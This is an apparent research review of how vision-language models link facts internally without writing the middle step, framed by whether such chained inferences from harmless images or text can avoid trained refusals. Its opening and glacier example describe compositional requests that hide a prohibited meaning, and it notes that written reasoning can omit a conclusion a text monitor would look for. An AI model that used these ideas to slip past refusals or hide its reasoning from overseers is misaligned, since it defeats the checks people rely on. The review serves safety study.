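# Latent reasoning in vision-language models and whether chained inferences can avoid refusal

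## What latent reasoning and refusal mean in a model that reads images

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text and replies in text. Its reply often depends on an intermediate conclusion that appears in neither the prompt nor the reply. For example, if someone uploads a photograph of a glacier and asks for the capital of the country it is in, the model may name the city without naming the country, although the answer depends on the country. Latent reasoning is inference that a model carries out in its internal activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) without writing it out as text.

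Developers also train these models to refuse certain requests. To refuse, a model has to detect that a request is prohibited, which is fairly easy when the request states the prohibited content in words. It is harder when the model can only infer the prohibited meaning by combining several harmless inputs. The model has to make that inference before it can detect that the request is prohibited, and even then it may not refuse.

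### How an image enters a language model

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. An image offers nothing to look up. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, set out the common solution formally. A vision encoder, which is a separate neural network already trained on images, turns the picture into a sequence of vectors $v_1, \dots, v_m$. An adapter, also called a projector or connector, maps each of these to the vector length that the language model expects, so that $p_i = \mathrm{proj}(v_i)$. The resulting image tokens join the text vectors $e_1, \dots, e_n$ in a single input sequence:

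$$x = [p_1, \dots, p_m, e_1, \dots, e_n]$$

The adapter can be as small as a linear map or a shallow network, even when the developers leave the language model's weights unchanged.

*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, turns an image into tokens. The encoder divides an 896 × 896 pixel image into a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels. Averaging neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 16 × 16, so the language model receives 256 tokens per image. These tokens don't have to correspond to words, and a glacier that fills the image is spread over most of them.

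The sequence then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part (usually called an MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) carries over to image inputs a description that researchers first developed for text. Every position has a running vector, its residual stream. Each part of a layer reads from that vector, computes something and adds the result back:

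$$h_i^{(\ell+1)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

Here $i$ is the position and $\ell$ is the layer. A forward pass is one run through all the layers. It produces one output token by converting the final vector at the last position into a score for every entry in the model's vocabulary. To produce the next token, the model runs again with the new token added to the input.

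A layer can use only what earlier layers have written, so layer 10 cannot use a conclusion that first appears in layer 30 of the same pass. Attention among text tokens also runs only from later positions to earlier ones. If a user puts two photographs before a question, the model processes the photographs without access to the question, so any inference about them that the question requires has to happen at the question's positions or later.

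### Adapter-based, native and cross-attention designs

*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) sorts vision-language models into three designs. Adapter-based models, such as the LLaVA series, follow the scheme above, in which developers connect a vision encoder to a finished language model. Native models learn from images and text together from the start of training. Cross-attention models keep image tokens out of the sequence, and the language model accesses them through additional attention blocks.

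The line between adapter-based and native models is much less clear than this suggests. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, reserve "native" for models trained from scratch on all kinds of input, with no pretrained language model or vision encoder. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) uses "natively multimodal" for a whole family in which every model except the 12-billion-parameter one has a frozen vision encoder. The model card for *Kimi K3*, a very large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also describes the model as natively multimodal and lists a vision encoder of 401 million parameters. An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, count Qwen2.5-VL as native, while Venhoff and colleagues class it as adapter-based. Because the term is a weak guide to a model's architecture, it is safer to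 ask whether the model has a separate encoder and how much joint training it has had.

Some models do without the encoder. In Gemma 4 12B, a single matrix multiplication with 35 million parameters replaces the 550-million-parameter encoder of the larger models, so the language model receives patches of 48 × 48 pixels almost raw. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained matched models with and without encoders in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* and found that, without one, the early layers of the language model take over its job. Another variant turns the image into discrete codes. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a model that represents a 512 × 512 image as 1,024 codes, which its developers added to the vocabulary after the text tokens. The component that makes those codes was trained only to reconstruct pixels, so the language model again has to build up the meaning itself.

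Flamingo, an early system that *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) uses as an example, kept most of its language model fixed and added cross-attention layers that let text positions look up image tokens. Most recent models insert image tokens into the text stream instead, according to *CASA* (Böhle, Royer and colleagues, 2025), which compares the two approaches. The difference can be large for questions about several pictures. With inserted tokens, the tokens of a question can attend to every picture directly. In the cross-attention design that *CASA* studies, a text token attends directly only to the most recent image, and information about an earlier picture reaches it in compressed form through tokens placed between the pictures. Other cross-attention designs keep several past images within reach.

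### Three things called latent reasoning

*The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a language model's explicit space, its input and output tokens, from its latent space, the continuous vectors in between. By that definition, nearly everything a model does is latent. Papers on latent reasoning define the term more narrowly, but their definitions vary.

One meaning of latent reasoning is inference within a forward pass. The model receives a two-step question and gives the final answer without writing out the first step. *Learning to Refine Hidden States for Reliable LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this as implicit computation, in which a model's hidden states may encode information it needs for the task even when its text never expresses it. Researchers call each step a hop, and they call the unstated result that links one hop to the next a bridge concept. In the glacier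 question, the bridge concept is the country. Any ordinary vision-language model could reason this way without special training or a special architecture.

Reasoning in continuous latent tokens is a deliberate change to how the model runs. Normally a model reduces its final vector to one token from the vocabulary before the next pass. Here it skips that reduction and feeds a vector back to itself. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes the loop as

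$$h_t = F_\theta\big(E(x),\, e_{1:t}\big)_{\text{last}}, \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

where $E(x)$ is the embedded prompt, $F_\theta$ the model, $h_t$ its vector at the last position and $g$ either a learned function or no change at all. After a set number of such steps the model goes back to writing words. The attraction is capacity. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) puts a text token at roughly 15 bits and a vector of 2,560 sixteen-bit numbers at 40,960, though that is an upper limit on what the vector can hold and no measure of what a model puts there. In the versions for images that Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, examined, a block typically has a fixed length of some 6 to 12 vectors, which training pushes towards an encoding of a helpful intermediate picture. Whether models make use of these vectors is a separate matter,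 and the four that Viveiros and colleagues tested largely ignored them.

The remaining meaning applies to models that reason in text. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer; Gemma 4 has an optional mode for it and Kimi K3 always does it. This text can leave out a conclusion that the answer depends on. A model might write that both landmarks lie in the same country and that the capital is Buenos Aires without ever writing "Argentina", so a check for that word would find nothing. The model still inferred the country somewhere in the forward passes that produced the text, so the computation may be no different from inference within a forward pass. This case is distinctive because the written reasoning doesn't match the reasoning that led to the answer.

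Each meaning of latent reasoning requires different evidence. Researchers can detect inference within a forward pass only from activations or carefully controlled behavioural tests. If the model uses continuous latent tokens, they can replace those specific vectors and see whether the answer changes. To identify an omitted conclusion, they have to compare what the model wrote with what its answer depended on.

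### Refusal as trained behaviour

After its first stage of training, a language model continues a harmful request much as it continues any other text. Refusal comes mostly from later training. Developers typically fine-tune the model on conversations in which harmful requests are politely refused, then reward it for refusing such requests and helping with the rest. Google DeepMind's report on Gemma 4 lists the kinds of content that its policies aim to prevent: sexual exploitation of children, dangerous instructions and encouragement of suicide, sexually explicit material, hate speech and harassment. The company filtered unsafe outputs from the data for later training and applied what the report calls train-time mitigations, which it doesn't describe in much detail. The report also credits examples of refusal with improving factual accuracy, but those examples teach a model to decline when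 it would otherwise make something up, rather than when a request is harmful.

Nothing in this procedure installs a rulebook for the model to consult. Training adjusts the weights so that certain patterns in the activations make the opening words of a refusal more likely. Researchers often summarise the effect as a refusal direction, a direction in activation space along which the tendency to refuse rises or falls. Which patterns move a model along that direction depends on the examples it learned from. If nearly all of them contained the harmful content in plain words, the model may have learned to respond to the words and to little else. That is a conjecture, and developers seldom publish enough about their refusal data for outsiders to check it. (A product may also run separate filters over inputs and outputs. They are distinct from the model's own refusals.)

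In a direct request, a single input contains the harmful meaning, either text that asks for the prohibited thing or an image that shows it. Compositional harm is a harmful meaning that arises only when individually harmless inputs are combined. The text might be an everyday question about "this", with the picture showing what "this" is, or two unremarkable pictures might together suggest something that neither shows alone. Checking the inputs separately correctly finds each one harmless. Only a check on the combined meaning could detect the harm, and that meaning doesn't exist until the model or a person puts the inputs together.

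### Tools for looking inside

Four methods recur in the research on hidden inferences. They answer different questions.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. Ogata and Nakashima (2026), in *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, trained probes to identify which of 31 concepts an image showed. In Qwen3-VL, which has a vision encoder, the probe was right 94.2% of the time at the language model's input. In Gemma 4 12B, which has no encoder, the probe's accuracy started at 8.4% and reached 95.5% at layer 21. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

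The logit lens takes a vector from the middle of the model and converts it to vocabulary scores, as if the model had stopped at that layer. It needs no training and returns readable words, but it works best near the final layers and can miss a lot. Krojer and colleagues found that the logit lens made 24% of image tokens interpretable, averaged over 15 vision-language models and all the layers they studied. Their own method, which compares each vector with the vectors of words in real sentences, made 68% interpretable. So if the logit lens doesn't return "Argentina" at some layer, that is poor evidence that the model has not identified the country.

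Activation patching tests whether an activation affects a model's output. A researcher replaces the activation with the corresponding one from another run and checks whether the output changes. If moving a vector from a run with an Argentine landmark into a run with a Chilean landmark changes the answer from Santiago to Buenos Aires, that vector carries information the answer depends on.

Steering adds a chosen direction $d$ to the activations $h$ with strength $\alpha$, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha d$, to push the model's behaviour one way or the other. This shows what the model does when the signal is present, but not that it would have produced the signal unaided. A strong enough push can also cause behaviour that no ordinary input would.

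### The glacier example

Venhoff and colleagues explain their study using a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier and a question about which country it is in. In a hypothetical case using the same photograph, an operator tells an assistant not to discuss Argentina. A user then sends the photograph with one of another Argentine landmark and asks for the capital of the country where both are located.

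To answer, the model has to identify the landmark in each photograph, infer the country from the landmarks, and then recall the country's capital. The bridge concept is Argentina, which the user never names. A photograph of ice doesn't in itself count as discussing Argentina, so the rule can apply only once the model has inferred the country. A compliant assistant would then decline, while one that misses the connection would answer "Buenos Aires".

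The example's main merit is that it is harmless, but it differs from real safety cases. The rule here is an instruction in the prompt, while refusals of dangerous requests come from training, and a model may handle the two differently. Each photograph also points to Argentina on its own, whereas in the hardest compositional cases no single input reveals the meaning. The operator's rule also contains the word "Argentina", so a probe that detects Argentina in the activations might be picking up the rule rather than the photographs. A real experiment would need a comparison run with the same rule and photographs from another country.

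With those limits, the example lets us state the problem precisely as three questions. Does the model represent Argentina as the country the photographs share? Does it also represent that the request therefore falls under the rule? And does that second representation reach the computation that produces refusal early enough and strongly enough to change the reply?

The reply alone rarely shows which steps the model completed. A wrong capital suggests that the inference failed, although the model may have identified the country and made a mistake only on the last hop. The answer "Buenos Aires" does not prove that the model inferred Argentina, since it may have learned to associate the glacier with the city directly. A refusal could come from a model that followed the whole chain or from one that tends to refuse any question about South America, which would be over-refusal, the rejection of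 a harmless request. The hardest cases to tell apart are a model that never connects the inferred country with the rule and one that makes the connection without any effect on its refusals. Both answer "Buenos Aires", but only the second has an internal signal that a developer could connect to refusal.

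## How a language model links two facts without writing the middle step

Most of what researchers know about unwritten chains of inference comes from text-only models and questions much like the one about the glacier. They write a fact as an entity, a relation and the entity it leads to, and they treat the relation as a function: country(Perito Moreno Glacier) = Argentina, and capital(Argentina) = Buenos Aires. A two-hop question feeds the output of one function into another:

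$$e_2 = r_1(e_1), \qquad e_3 = r_2(e_2) = r_2(r_1(e_1))$$

For the prompt "The capital of the country that contains the Perito Moreno Glacier is", $e_1$ is the glacier, $e_2$ is Argentina, and $e_3$ is Buenos Aires. Argentina, which the prompt never mentions, is the bridge concept (papers on factual questions usually call it the bridge entity). Longer chains nest more functions. Replacing the glacier's name with a photograph adds a hop.

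Models often answer both single questions correctly but get the combined one wrong, which researchers call the compositionality gap. This gap matters for refusal because applying a rule to an inferred concept is much like a second hop. The model has to infer Argentina and then use it to retrieve the rule.

### The standard account, layer by layer

In the usual account, the model looks up the country in its early layers, at the last token of the glacier's name, and the residual stream there comes to encode Argentina. In the middle layers, attention carries that information to the last token of the prompt, where the later layers look up the capital and produce the answer. The first lookup has to finish before the layers that perform the second. If the weights that link Argentina to Buenos Aires are around layer 10 but the residual stream doesn't encode Argentina until layer 15, the model has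 already passed the layers that could have used it.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) developed this account in *Hopping Too Late* by testing six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 82,020 two-hop queries that they built from Wikidata. They read the activations with Patchscopes, which copies a vector into a placeholder in a different prompt and has the model describe what the vector stands for. When a model answered correctly, they could read the bridge concept at the end of the first entity's name in 46% to 75% of cases, depending on the model, and the answer at the last token in 71% to 86%. In the 40-layer Llama 2 13B, the bridge first appeared at layer 7.7 on average and the answer at layer 16.9.

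Biran and colleagues collected queries where a model could recall both facts but still got the combination wrong. They suspected that the bridge between the facts had appeared too late in the model's layers, which is what the paper's title refers to. The averages support this only weakly, since the bridge appeared later in the failures for four of the six models and slightly earlier for the other two. Stronger evidence comes from back-patching, which takes the vector at one position in a later layer and inserts it at the same position in an earlier layer, so that it passes through some layers a second time. For up to 66% of the failed queries, at least one such patch produced the right answer. Finding that patch required trying many pairs of layers and already knowing the answer, so the figure shows only how many failures are repairable in principle.

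*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) gives causal evidence that Gemma 2 27B uses the bridge. The prompts listed pairs such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris." and ended on a city, so the model had to work out both the city's country and that the answer should be a capital. The researchers took the output of two attention heads in layer 24 from a run about telephone calling codes and inserted it into a run about capitals. If the calling-code prompt ended on a Canadian city, the model became more likely to answer the capitals prompt with "Ottawa". The calling-code task doesn't require "Ottawa", so those heads must have passed on something closer to "Canada". In one such experiment, inserting the output put the new capital among the model's top ten candidates at least 73% of the time and made it the top candidate more than 40% of the time, from an original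 rank usually in the hundreds or thousands. The 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 had only a weak, noisy form of the same mechanism.

### The first large test

It was unclear whether ordinary pretrained models took this route at all when Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues began this line of work in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024). They ran 45,595 prompts, covering 52 combinations of relations, through three sizes of Llama 2. A typical prompt was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", with Stevie Wonder as the bridge between the two facts.

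To test the first hop, they replaced part of the description so that it no longer pointed to Stevie Wonder, for example by naming a different song. They then used the logit lens to check whether the original wording gave his name a higher score, which they called the entity recall score. For the second hop they nudged an activation $x$ in the direction that raised this score and watched the output:

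$$\hat{x} = x + \alpha\,\nabla_x \mathrm{EntRec}(x), \qquad \left.\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathrm{CnstScore}(\hat{x})\right|_{\alpha=0} > 0\ ?$$

EntRec measures how strongly the model recalls Stevie Wonder, and CnstScore measures how closely its output for the two-step prompt matches its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If stronger recall makes the two outputs more alike, the model is using Stevie Wonder as the bridge between the two facts. Chance is 50% on each test.

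At the best layer, changing the song gave the expected result 71% of the time in the smallest model and 78% in the largest. The second-hop test succeeded 64%, 65% and 61% of the time, from the smallest model to the largest, so scale improved recall of the bridge but not its use. In the smallest model, both tests succeeded on at most 46% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance.

Results differ widely between relation types, which the averages don't show. Yang and colleagues found strong evidence of the full route for up to 23% of relation types. They summarize this as the model using the route for more than 80% of prompts, but their cut-off for the two hops together was 64%, the product of 80% for each. Questions whose middle step was a country, such as the anthem of the country that a named president leads, scored well in all three models. Both tests measure small shifts in scores, not whether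 the model answers correctly.

### Ruling out shortcuts

A model may also answer correctly without linking two facts, because it has learned to connect the glacier to Buenos Aires directly. Biran and colleagues screened for this by deleting part of each query and discarding the queries that a model could still answer. In 2025, the researchers who ran the Llama 2 tests went further by excluding queries whose starting entity and answer appear together in pretraining text, and queries a model could answer by guessing. They then scored each model only on combinations of facts that it knew separately.

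The remaining success depended heavily on the type of bridge. The best models combined the facts about 80% of the time when the bridge was a country and about 5% of the time when it was a year. The glacier question is therefore one of the easy cases, and success on it would be little evidence of how models handle less familiar bridges.

Searching pretraining text for every possible overlap is hard, and a search can miss a paraphrase. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, published by the UK AI Security Institute, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this problem by inventing 693 chains of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They fine-tuned four models on them, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could practise combining facts. For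 the other 243, it included only the separate facts, each in its own document and in 30 different wordings, so no text connected the first person with the spouse's birthplace. A model that named these spouses' birthplaces better than chance could not have memorised the answers, and would have had to link the two facts through the spouse.

All four models recalled the single facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they could write out the steps, but their accuracy stayed at chance when they had to answer immediately. Balesni and colleagues could measure the probability of the correct city in two of the models, and it was no higher than that of a random city from the test set.

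The result changed when one of the facts was real. In one case, the experimenters taught Llama 3 8B that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model learned over 99% of the invented facts and knew about 65% of the real ones. It answered roughly 20% of the combined questions correctly, a little under a third of what it would have scored if it had always linked the facts it knew. Because the person is fictional, the model could not have memorised the answer, so this is probably the cleanest demonstration that a language model can make a two-hop inference internally. Models also scored above zero when both facts were invented and appeared in the same training document, but that document itself links the first name to the final answer.

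### Why the second lookup fails

The failure on invented facts counts against the idea that timing alone explains the problem. If models stored facts in random layers, they would look up the country before the capital about half the time, and accuracy would be near 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the order by training layers 0 to 12 on the facts needed first and layers 12 to 24 on those needed second, but accuracy didn't improve. They suggested instead that the bridge has two incompatible roles. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output. To find Hay's birthplace, it needs "Hay" as an input, and the two internal forms may not match.

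Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found much the same mismatch in a model small enough to study closely. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 artificial facts and 273,600 two-hop questions, but left 5% of the facts out of the two-hop questions. With enough training, the model answered new two-hop questions perfectly if both facts had appeared in other two-hop questions. It also improved clearly when only the first fact had been left out. When the second fact had been left out, accuracy stayed near chance, although the model could reliably recall that fact when asked for it alone.

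According to Zhang and colleagues, when a model is asked directly for the capital of Argentina, its lower layers find Buenos Aires and its upper layers only convert it into an output word. When the question identifies Argentina by a glacier instead, the lower layers find the country and the upper layers have to look up the capital, which they have not learned to do for that fact because the lower layers have always done it. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by fitting a linear map from layer 5 to the final layer. The map was almost exact for single facts but much less accurate for two-hop questions, where the upper layers still had a lookup to do.

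The top four layers were then made to share weights with the bottom four, so that the model uses the same weights to look up both facts. Accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact had never been combined with another in training, and to 84% when neither fact had. With Wikidata facts written in ordinary English, the figures were 79% and 66%. The bridge entity's representation in the middle of the network also became more like its representation as an input word, with cosine similarity rising from about zero to 0.81. Back-patching does something similar by hand, which suggests that it helped by doing more than giving the model extra time.

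A model may therefore need to see a concept used as a middle step during training before it can use it that way itself. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested this with biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. Small GPT-2 models trained on the biographies alone answered 97% of questions about a single fact, but only about 1% of two-hop questions, such as when someone's friend was born. The researchers then added two-hop material for some of the people and left the rest with plain biographies. Two-hop accuracy reached up to 76% for people in the first group who were left out of later fine-tuning, but stayed at 1% to 2% for people with plain biographies under all nine versions of the added material.

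Surprisingly, training text that spelled out the bridge ("X's friend is Y, and Y was born in...") did not raise accuracy by itself, while text that left the bridge unstated raised it to 54%, or 71% in a terse database-like format. Models seem to learn to skip the middle step by practicing on text that skips it. The models were small, though, and Karmim and colleagues leave open whether the long, varied documents in real pretraining data happen to provide the same practice.

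Scala and Finland may well appear in many training texts as a step towards another fact, which would explain why Llama 3 could use them as bridges for invented people but could not use Hay. It would also explain why countries work so much better as bridges than years. This is slightly worrying for safety, because a harmful meaning that arises only from an unusual combination of inputs may be a concept that training texts seldom use as such a step. None of these experiments tested this with harmful concepts.

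The amount of training data a model needs rises steeply with the length of the chain. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models on questions with two, three and four hops, using 20 possible relations. The models learned to answer unseen questions at every length, but three hops took 10 times as many training questions as two, and four hops took 100 times as many. Most of the increase came from the number of ways to combine relations. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation at each of the first two steps of a four-hop question, the original amount of data was enough.

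### When the answer appears before the bridge

The models of Yao and colleagues resolved their bridges in order, from shallow layers to deep ones. Pretrained models don't always follow this order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four hops, in cases where the model got the full question and each individual fact right. In two-hop questions, the bridge was readable before the answer, as expected. In Llama 3, the bridge was readable from layer 4.6 on average and the answer from layer 10.1. In four-hop questions, Llama 3's final answer was readable at the last token from layer 4.2, before the first bridge appeared at layer 5.6 on the original entity. GPT-J's averages for four hops kept the expected order (5.4 for the first bridge and 9.5 for the answer), so the strength of the effect varies between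 models.

Liu and colleagues propose that shallow layers use all the words so far to recall many loosely related facts at once, and that attention in deeper layers picks out the relevant ones. The words "the capital of the country" might activate several capitals before the model has identified the country. When they disrupted activations to test which ones mattered, GPT-J's answers relied heavily on this early recall at the end of the prompt, especially in longer chains. Llama 3, the stronger model, depended much more on activations at the position of the original entity, where the step-by-step route begins. It therefore looks closer to the standard account than the early appearance of its answers suggests. An answer that is readable at layer 4 may also be only one of many candidates.

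This complicates the search for a missed refusal. A glacier question with a photograph has at least three hops. If the model can partly guess Buenos Aires before it has resolved Argentina, there may be no single layer where Argentina must be present for the model to answer correctly. An experiment that looks for Argentina in one expected place could wrongly conclude that the model never inferred it.

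### What stronger models can do

The models in these experiments are small or old by current standards. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested much more capable models on real facts that seldom occur together. One question, for example, asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in year X, where X is 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. Always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

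| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were measured with filler, a count from 1 to 300 placed after the question. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. Filler contains no information about the question, but it gives the model more token positions at which to compute. It adds no layers, so the improvement is hard to explain if having too few layers is the only obstacle. Any long prompt might have some of the same effect. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance.

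Greenblatt could not switch off reasoning for the Gemini tests, and instead counted any reply that came back with reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt puts the chance that hidden reasoning seriously inflated the Gemini scores at slightly under 10%. Gemini is also not the only evidence for the trend. In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would keep struggling to combine facts without written steps, and suggested testing them on the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered correctly in all 128 attempts. Newer models have come out since, so these scores are better read as a lower bound on what current models can do.

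Even so, combining facts remained harder than recalling them one at a time. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 99.7% of Greenblatt's single questions, and 96.8% of the chained ones when it could reason in writing. It also did far better when the prompt supplied the facts. With a lookup table for each hop, and the question and tables repeated, it completed two- and three-hop chains perfectly and more than 75% of four-hop chains. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in retrieving facts from the model's weights partway through a chain. This matters for images because a picture puts some of the evidence in the prompt, but the model must still recall what that evidence implies.

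## How a picture supplies the first step, and what several pictures add

If a user types "Perito Moreno Glacier", the model receives the name as tokens and can start recalling facts about the glacier in its first layers. If the user supplies a photograph instead, the model first has to work out which glacier it shows. Recognition is therefore an extra hop, and the question about the capital becomes capital(country(recognise(photograph))). Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of its factual knowledge a model fails to recall because of this hop.

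The researchers drew images from Wikipedia and had GPT-4.1 write 15,000 questions about the things shown, such as who invented the object in the picture. Each vision-language model first had to name the thing. They discarded the question if it got the name wrong, so that failed recognition would not count as failed recall. They then gave the text-only model underneath (its backbone) the same question with the name in place of the picture, and continued until each pair of models had answered 1,000 questions. For models with no separate backbone, such as GPT-4o, they compared the same model's answers to names and to pictures.

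Eleven of the 14 models did worse with pictures. The table shows six of the 14, with and without a few sentences of written reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Name | Picture | Name, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixtral-Large (124B) | 68% | 56% | 72% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
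| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | 79% | 79% |

The LLaVA models lost the most. Neither Gemma 3 model lost any points, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored four points higher with pictures than its backbone did with names. Size alone doesn't close the gap, since Pixtral-Large is one of the biggest models in the set and still lost 12 points. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-VL benefited from its long multimodal training, on more than 4 trillion tokens. A few of the 11 losses are only two to four points, which could be partly noise with 1,000 questions.

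### Where the text model's route breaks

To find which layers the models relied on, the researchers used attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. They added random noise to the tokens that identify the thing (its name for the text model, the image tokens for the vision-language model) and measured how far the predicted answer moved, as a divergence $L$ between the clean and noisy predictions. Each attention or MLP part of each layer $\ell$ then gets a score at each token $t$:

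$$a_{\ell}(t) = \left|\sum_d \frac{\partial L}{\partial H^{\text{noisy}}_{\ell}(t,d)}\,\Big(H^{\text{clean}}_{\ell}(t,d) - H^{\text{noisy}}_{\ell}(t,d)\Big)\right|$$

$H$ is the output of that part and $d$ indexes its dimensions. The bracketed term is the change caused by the noise, and the gradient measures how sensitive the prediction is to that output. Their product estimates the effect of restoring the clean output, so each layer doesn't need a separate run.

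In the text models, two locations scored highly: the early layers at the name's tokens, where MLPs add facts about the named entity to the residual stream, and the middle-to-late layers at the last token. In the three LLaVA models tested, only the second location was active. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both, whether they received a name or a picture.

Linear probes suggested why. At each layer, a probe classified the object in an image as one of 50 kinds, using activations averaged over the question's tokens. In the LLaVA models, accuracy stayed poor until the middle-to-late layers, while in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B it was high throughout. So by the time a LLaVA model has identified the glacier, it has already passed the layers that would have supplied "Argentina". Biran and colleagues proposed the same timing problem for text, where it occurs one hop later. But the probes used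 only the question's tokens, so a LLaVA model might have identified the object earlier at the image's token positions and been slow to pass the result on.

For each LLaVA model, the causal test used 100 questions that the backbone had answered correctly but the full model had not. Venhoff and colleagues took the outputs of the backbone's early MLPs at the name's tokens and inserted them into the vision-language model. Because a picture has no name tokens, they used gradients to choose the position where the insertion would push the model most strongly towards the backbone's answer. This recovered 35% of the lost accuracy on average, compared with 16% at random positions and 13% for back-patching, which feeds activations from later layers back through earlier ones.

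The result is good evidence that the LLaVA models lack something their backbones' early layers supply, but weaker evidence that timing is the whole cause. The inserted outputs came from a run that had the name, so they may already have contained the country. The method for choosing a position used the backbone's answer as its target, and almost two-thirds of the gap remained.

Written reasoning helped some models more than patching did. Pixtral-Large rose from 56% to 71%, almost level with its backbone. Writing the name should help because layer 10 can't use a conclusion that first appears in layer 25, however many tokens follow, but it can use a written name, which enters at the first layer. Describing a picture in words must also help in some other way, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which seems to recognise objects early, gained 15 points with pictures while its backbone gained only 5 with names.

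### Whether the gap has closed

*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, by Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), supports early recognition in at least one model family. They took the internal vector for a word such as "Jupiter" at a given layer of Gemma 3 4B and optimised an image until its vector at that layer pointed the same way. If GPT-5, which had no part in the optimisation, could say what the image depicted, Gemma's vectors for the word and the picture had something real in common. With a hint about the category, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and 70% of the seasons in images made from layer 1. These figures are lower bounds, because an unrecognisable image doesn't show that the representations are unaligned. The finding contradicts the common view that image and text representations align only in later layers, but it fits what Venhoff and colleagues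 found in the larger Gemma 3 models. However, seasons and animals are much easier to identify than one particular glacier.

Newer models still do worse with pictures, though it is less clear that late recognition is the cause. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy on encyclopedic questions fell by roughly 8 to 28 points when a picture replaced the name, with the largest drop in GPT-5.2. That comparison includes pictures the models couldn't identify. *GraphSeer* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on two sets of questions and measured recognition separately. The model could name the pictured thing for 35% and 47% of the questions. It answered 6% and 11% correctly from the photograph, and 8% and 14% when the question gave the name. *GraphSeer* treats the difference as a two-hop gap, but failed recognition alone could explain a difference of two or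 three points. The bigger obstacle was that the model got most of these obscure facts wrong even when given the name.

### Keeping several pictures apart

With two photographs, the model has to recognise both, keep track of which features belong to which photograph, and relate the two. The vision encoder usually processes each image separately, so only the language model can relate them. Its tokens can't attend to later ones, so the second photograph's tokens can draw on the first photograph, but not the reverse.

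This makes the order of the pictures matter even when it shouldn't. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models*, shuffled the images in questions whose answers don't depend on order. Between the best and worst orderings, nearly 30% of answers changed in most of the open models they tested, and about 25% in GPT-4o. The open models did best on the last images, while GPT-4o did worst on the middle ones. Accuracy became more even across positions, but lower, when the researchers either let every image attend to all the others or blocked attention between images. Blocking it lowered accuracy more. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the figures may be lower now.

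Models also receive markers that show where each image begins and ends. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding through Delimiter Token Scaling*, found that removing or replacing these markers lowered scores by about 10 percentage points. An image's tokens attend strongly to their own marker, which labels them by adding much the same vector to each. These labels don't fully separate the images. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, multiplying the markers' activations by a constant roughly halved the attention from a third image to the first two and raised the model's score on one multi-image benchmark from 37% to 42%, although most larger models gained far less.

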